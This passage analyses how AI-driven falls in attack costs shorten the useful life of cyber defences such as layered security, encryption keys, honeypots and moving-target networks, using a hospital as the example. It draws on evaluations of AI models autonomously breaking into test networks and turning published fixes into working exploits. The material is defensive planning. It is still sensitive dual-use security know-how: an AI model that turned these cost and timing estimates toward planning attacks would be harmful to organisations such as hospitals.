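Several weak layers of defence can together give strong protection. If each layer fails 43 per cent of the time, an attacker who makes five attempts against ten layers has about a 0.1 per cent chance of getting through. Adding 17 more layers would give about the same protection against five million attempts. Extra layers therefore work rather like extra bits in an encryption key, though each layer takes far more resources to add than a bit and may make the system harder to use. The layers also have to be separate, since a stolen administrator's password might get an intruder past five of them at once. Lohn also notes that a flaw in a public web service may have few defences in front of it.

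The defender's advantage mostly disappears if the attacker can beat the layers one at a time, as it does when an attacker can guess a key piece by piece. If there are 15 layers and each lets through 5 per cent of attacks, an attacker that must pass them all in a single attempt would need about 33 billion billion attempts. An attacker that can learn to beat each layer in turn would fail only about 19 times per layer, or 285 times in all.

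Detection can restore much of what the defender has lost. Lohn supposes that the defender notices 5 per cent of attempts and each time removes the intruder and repairs every layer. An attacker then has to get through about 285 failures unnoticed. Lohn estimates a less than 5 per cent chance that any of 100,000 attackers would manage this.

That figure is too optimistic because it treats every attacker as needing exactly the average number of attempts, when some will need far fewer. On Lohn's other assumptions, an attacker has about a 51 per cent chance of passing each layer before the defender notices a failed attempt. Four or five of the 100,000 attackers would then get through all 15 layers, so a breach would be almost certain. Reducing the risk to below 5 per cent would take 22 layers. Lohn's main conclusion still holds, since seven more layers make up for the error, but the defender has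 to respond to every alarm.

Relative speed matters more than the number of attempts. Suppose the defender takes as long, on average, to notice an intruder as the intruder takes to get through one layer. Then about one intruder in 22,000 gets through ten layers unnoticed. If intruders become twice as fast and the defender doesn't, about one in 148 gets through. If they become ten times as fast, more than one in three gets through, and the defender would need 100 layers to return to the original risk.

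### The ratios compared

The table compares what each side pays as the defender adds more of each defence.

| Defence | Defender's cost | Attacker's cost | What breaks the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer encryption key | Very little per bit | Doubles with each bit | A mathematical shortcut, a faulty design, a stolen key |
| One-time pad | A random bit for each bit of message | No amount of computing is enough | Using a pad twice, or losing it |
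| Secret sharing | One more safe place per share | One more break-in per share needed | One flaw that opens several places |
| Independent layers | One more system to run | Multiplied with each layer | A route around several layers, or beating them one by one unnoticed |
| Limit on attempts | Some locked-out users | Extra computing doesn't help | Many accounts or identities |
| Moving attackers to a copy | About $2 of planning, plus a second copy | A full attack each time | An attacker that changes identity |
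| More decoy servers | Rises with each decoy | Rises in proportion | Recognising the decoys |
| AI-run honeypot | Rises with each request | 3.5 times the defender's on average, but as low as 0.28 | A cheaper attacking model, or scripts that send many requests |
| Proof-of-work | Almost nothing, but honest visitors pay | The same as an honest visitor's, or less | Faster or stolen computers |

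## How long could an advantage last?

These ratios all depend on what an attack costs, and AI is making attacks cheaper. A defence that makes an attack unprofitable today can therefore stop working later, even if nobody finds a fault in it.

### A simple model

Suppose an attack on the hospital costs R times what it is worth to the attacker, and the cost halves every h months. After t months the cost has fallen by a factor of 2^(t/h), and the attack starts to pay once that factor reaches R. This takes

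h × log2(R) months

where log2(R) is the number of halvings that bring R down to 1.

If h is 6, an attack that costs twice what it is worth stays unprofitable for half a year. An attack that costs 1,000 times what it is worth stays unprofitable for about five years, and one that costs 2^80 times as much as it is worth, for forty. This value of h is only an illustration, so the table also gives a faster and a slower rate.

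| Attack's cost divided by its value (R) | h = 3 months | h = 6 months | h = 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 months | 6 months | 1 year |
| 1,000 | 2.5 years | 5 years | 10 years |
| 2^80 | 20 years | 40 years | 80 years |

Each doubling of R adds h months to the advantage, however the defender achieves it. If h = 6, adding one bit to a key and doubling the number of decoys each add six months, but the extra bit costs almost nothing. The decoys may still be affordable if the hospital's computing costs also halve every six months, because it could then double their number that often without spending more.

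The formula leaves out new methods of attack, which can end any of these advantages immediately. The attack on the signature scheme HAWK cut its estimated security by at least 20 bits, equal to ten years of protection if h is 6. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance each month that somebody finds a method that makes a defence worthless. With h = 6, a ratio of 1,000 would then last 3.7 years on average instead of five, and a ratio of 2^80 would last about eight years instead of forty. A huge ratio therefore gives very long protection only if the risk of a new method is tiny.

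### How fast attacks are getting cheaper

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* has the longest series of measurements. It rates hacking tasks by how long they would take a human expert, then estimates the length of task that the best models complete 80 per cent of the time. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had lowered its estimate of the doubling time to 4.7 months. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, did substantially better than either trend.

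AISI gave every model the same allowance of 2.5 million tokens per task, so when the length of task a model can complete doubles, the same number of tokens replaces about twice as much expert work. If token prices stay the same, the cost of an hour's worth of expert hacking halves over the same period, so h is a little under five months.

This estimate is rough because only six of the tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and the newest models solved nearly all of those. But the estimate of 4.7 months stays between 4.1 and 5.0 if any one of the earlier models is left out. AISI also calculates a similar figure, 4.2 months, from software engineering tests by the research organisation METR.

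Prices suggest that costs may fall even faster. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares the costs of pairs of models on short hacking tasks that both always solved. Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, and GLM-5.2, released four months later, cost $6.12, so the cost halved every three months. Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, and DeepSeek V4-Pro, released five months later, cost $0.28, a halving in less than a month.

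Costs are unlikely to keep falling that fast, because part of the saving comes from switching to a cheaper supplier, which an attacker can do only once. DeepSeek V4-Pro also did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a long simulated attack, even though Sonnet 4.5 was seven months older and not among the best hacking models.

The cost of an attack can also fall suddenly. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the Zero Energy network. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt to break in. GPT-6 Astra succeeded at a median cost of $429, and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra at $168. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected the network to hold out much longer. Fitting a smooth curve to the older model's results would not have predicted this, because that model never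 succeeded and so had no cost per success to extrapolate from.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) measured another jump by combining about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one score. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. In the simple model, a seven-month jump shortens the life of every defence by that amount. A defence with a ratio of 1,000 would still last more than four years, but one with a ratio of 2 would end immediately.

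The benchmarks mostly measured how well models exploit known flaws. The evidence that Mythos Preview was better at finding flaws is weaker. The number of serious flaws that 21 notable organisations recorded was 142 per cent above its 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May, but this may partly reflect heavier use of the model, because Anthropic's programme for securing software had provided up to $100 million of credit for using it. In curl, a heavily checked code library whose maintainers had already used other AI tools, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. So h may be shorter for exploiting flaws than for finding them.

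An h of six months is probably somewhat generous to the defender for attacks that rely on AI doing the work of skilled hackers. It is too pessimistic for guessing random keys, which depends only on the price of computing. That price has historically taken about two years to halve. At that rate, a ratio of 2^80 would last 160 years if nobody found a shortcut.

### When ordinary attackers catch up

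Most criminals can't freely use the models that set these records. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic run their best models on their own computers, where they can refuse requests, watch for misuse and ban users. An *open-weight model* is one that anybody can download, and its users can remove the safeguards and run it unmonitored. When ordinary attackers gain an ability therefore depends largely on how long open-weight models take to catch up with the companies' best models.

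AISI found that the best open-weight models of mid-2026 hacked about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The lag had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Barry puts it at six to seven months for the newer GLM-5.3 in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The gap in general ability may be smaller. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) calculated that the leading Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind on 3 December 2026. These studies use different tests, so they don't show whether the lag has grown or shrunk since the summer.

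An earlier AISI network, The Last Ones, gives a more concrete example. The full attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it. About three months later, TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reported that Kimi K3 had completed it in one of ten attempts. A later version of Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten.

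In other tests, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found the model significantly weaker than the newest closed models. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* suggests that it mainly lacks the reliability to sustain a long attack, rather than basic security knowledge. An unreliable model is still dangerous to a hospital that doesn't notice failed attempts, because an attacker can run it ten times.

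If the lag stays at six or seven months, an open-weight model will be able to solve Zero Energy by about June 2027. AISI cautions that its measured lag doesn't predict whether open-weight models will match the latest jumps as quickly as they matched earlier gains.

### Keys, moving targets and decoys age differently

A key weakens slowly until somebody finds a mathematical shortcut, and the defender may not hear about it at the time. BagheeraAltered (2026) reports in *AI found critical cryptography flaws but the labs won’t say where* that on 5 December OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed that unreleased models had helped each company find weaknesses in existing cryptography. The weaknesses do not affect NIST's new standards, and both companies say there is no immediate threat to the public. But they haven't said which algorithms are weak, what an attack would cost or whether it needs a quantum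 computer, so the hospital can't calculate how long its current keys will last.

The two companies plan to move their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, years earlier than they had intended. From 15 March 2027, Chrome will also stop trusting the P-256 keys that certificate authorities use to vouch for websites. P-256 is the curve whose seed Claude had traced. Ben-Sasson (2026), in *Will AI really defeat cryptography?*, agrees that there is no immediate threat but considers it urgent to prepare.

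Encryption also has to last longer than other defences. A decoy only has to work while the attacker is in the network, but an attacker can copy encrypted files now and decrypt them later if someone discovers how to break the encryption. Changing the key wouldn't protect those copies. Martin (2026) notes in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that some data collected today could still do damage in ten years. A child's medical records could stay sensitive for much longer than that.

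A moving target defence becomes less effective as attackers get faster. GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours to break into Zero Energy, and GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4. Suppose the network had changed once a day and each change had forced the attacker to start again. A 42.6-hour attack could never have finished, while a 15.4-hour attack started at a random time would have finished before the next change about 36 per cent of the time.

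The defender can respond by changing the network more often, but the controller's speed limits how often. On the emulated campus of 500 machines, the controller needed at least 3.6 seconds to change all the addresses. A defender who starts with hourly changes can therefore halve the interval about ten times before reaching that limit. If attackers halve the time they need every six months, the defender can keep pace for about five years, by which point the controller is doing about 1,000 times as much work as at the start.

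Decoys can work well until somebody publishes the signs that give them away, and then they suddenly lose much of their value. Developers can fix those signs, but the fix doesn't help a honeypot that nobody updates. In the internet survey that Cordeiro and colleagues cite, 27 per cent of honeypots had gone 31 months without an update, so any sign published in that time could still have exposed them. If the cost of attacks halves every six months, it falls about 36-fold over the same period.

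An old honeypot can help attackers. Versions of Cowrie before 2.9.0 have a flaw that lets an outsider use them to flood other computers with traffic, and Cowrie made up 1,938 of the 7,605 honeypots in the survey. Some signs that reveal a honeypot may also be hard to remove with an update. Cordeiro and colleagues mention a study in which researchers distinguished fake industrial controllers from real ones using only the timing of their replies.

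A hospital that installs a honeypot and never updates it may therefore have a useful alarm for a year or two. After that, the honeypot may fool only attackers who haven't read the research. The hospital would do better to buy decoys as a service from a supplier that keeps them up to date.

### Borrowing a stronger defender

In the simple model, only the attacker improves. If a hospital could hire or download a defender that improves just as fast, it might keep the same advantage indefinitely.

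*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* set AI defenders against an AI attacker in simulated networks. The attacker's success rates ranged from 41 to 100 per cent without opposition and from 0 to 55 per cent against the defenders, but the two ranges aren't directly comparable because the researchers tested fewer networks with defenders. In a military intelligence scenario, the attacker took over all 16 machines when unopposed and none when an AI defended the network. In a company network, the defender cut the number of captured machines by 45 per cent and slowed the attacker's progress by a factor of three.

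The defenders could close weaknesses as well as watch for intruders and respond to them, so the comparison with undefended networks doesn't show how much of the benefit came from ordinary hardening. All the researchers work for Alias Robotics or for CYBER RANGES, which supplied the military and company networks.

The most useful result for the hospital is that alias2-mini, a smaller model that an organisation can run on its own computers, defended the simpler networks as well as Claude Opus 4.6 did, even though it was a very poor attacker. When attacking, it captured none of the targets in one set of networks and one of 27 in another. When defending, it finished its first round of hardening in 3 to 5 minutes, compared with 4 to 15 for the larger model.

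The weaker defender failed in the company network, even though it detected the attacker ten times as fast as Opus 4.6 did. It didn't replace the passwords and keys that the attacker could use, and it locked itself out of machines it was supposed to protect. The attacker captured 11 of 13 machines, as many as with no defender. The researchers conclude that knowing more about the network than the attacker does cannot make up for a capability gap when the defence requires active judgement. This fits the earlier experiments with decoys, where small models did well at tasks carefully prepared for them.

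Real organisations have begun to borrow capability too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. A critic named Papadatos calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Hugging Face employs many AI specialists, so its experience is weak evidence of how two technicians would fare with the same model. They might also have to let the model change passwords and disconnect machines at night without their approval, and a mistake like alias2-mini's could lock doctors out of patient records.

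### Attackers with better models

Borrowing works only if the hospital can get a model nearly as good as the attacker's. At present, restrictions on the strongest models mostly favour defenders. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* describes how Anthropic at first limited Mythos Preview to a few major technology companies, so they could repair their software before attackers had anything similar. A hospital benefits indirectly when it installs the repaired software.

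The position would reverse if a government kept a powerful model for its own hackers, or if thieves stole one from an AI company. By the simple model's rough estimate, an attacker whose tools are a year ahead of everybody else's can attack profitably a year sooner. This removes one of the forty years of protection that a ratio of 2^80 provides, one of the five from a ratio of 1,000, and all of the protection from a ratio of 2. Defences with narrow margins, such as decoys and frequent address changes, are therefore the first to fail against an attacker with secret capabilities.

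The hospital would also struggle to tell that this had happened. It can test its decoys against the models it can obtain, but a good result wouldn't show that they fool a better model. A secret mathematical discovery would be worse, because it could make a large ratio worthless without any visible sign. The safest preparation is to rely on defences that don't require the hospital to guess how clever the attacker is, such as backups disconnected from the network.

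### What the time is good for

Rearranging the formula gives the starting ratio the hospital needs to stay protected until it finishes a job. For a job that takes T months, the attack must initially cost at least 2^(T/h) times what it is worth. The job lengths in the table are only examples.

| Job | Time it takes | Ratio needed if h = 6 | Ratio needed if h = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installing an update | 1 month | 1.1 | 1.3 |
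| Replacing an old server | 18 months | 8 | 64 |
| Replacing the whole records system | 5 years | About 1,000 | About 1 million |

Halving h squares the ratio that the hospital needs. This barely changes the ratio for an update but greatly increases it for a five-year project, so a hospital that expects AI progress to speed up should do long projects in short stages, starting with the systems exposed to the internet.

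AI attackers can now exploit some flaws before users receive the fix. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, tested whether GLM-5.3 could work out attacks on the Firefox browser from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. The model produced working attacks for six releases at roughly $1,000 each. A hospital that installed every update on the day it arrived would still have been exposed. Randomisation and decoys are most useful in such gaps between a fix's publication and its delivery.

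Most organisations' own procedures cause longer delays. Maschmeyer expects AI to help defenders overall, but only if patching gets faster, because bureaucracy and divided responsibility often determine how soon a repair happens. A hospital, for example, might need approval from a scanner's maker before updating the computer attached to it. If its defences delay attackers, the hospital could use that time to settle such approvals in advance and list the machines it has forgotten.

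Some old systems can't be repaired because their makers no longer support them, so the hospital has to replace them or cut them off from the network. Rebuilding also lets it separate systems that currently share passwords, so that an intruder in one can't easily enter another. These measures don't guarantee security. Zero Energy followed many recommended practices, and both models still compromised it. But nobody was watching that network, and an attack lasting 15 hours gives an alert defender many chances to interrupt it.

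The most durable use of the time is *formal verification*, which means mathematically proving that a program has a certain property for every possible input. For example, a proof might show that the program never writes outside its own memory. If the proof is sound, no input can break that rule, however cheap or clever an attacker's tools become. The simple model doesn't apply here because falling costs can't make an impossible attack profitable.

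A proof covers only the property it states, and it assumes that the hardware and the tools that built the program work correctly. A program that never misuses its memory could still pass an outsider's commands to a database, as the one in Argentina did. The hospital's technicians would also have to rely on its suppliers to verify the software, and verification would not stop an intruder who logs in with a stolen password.
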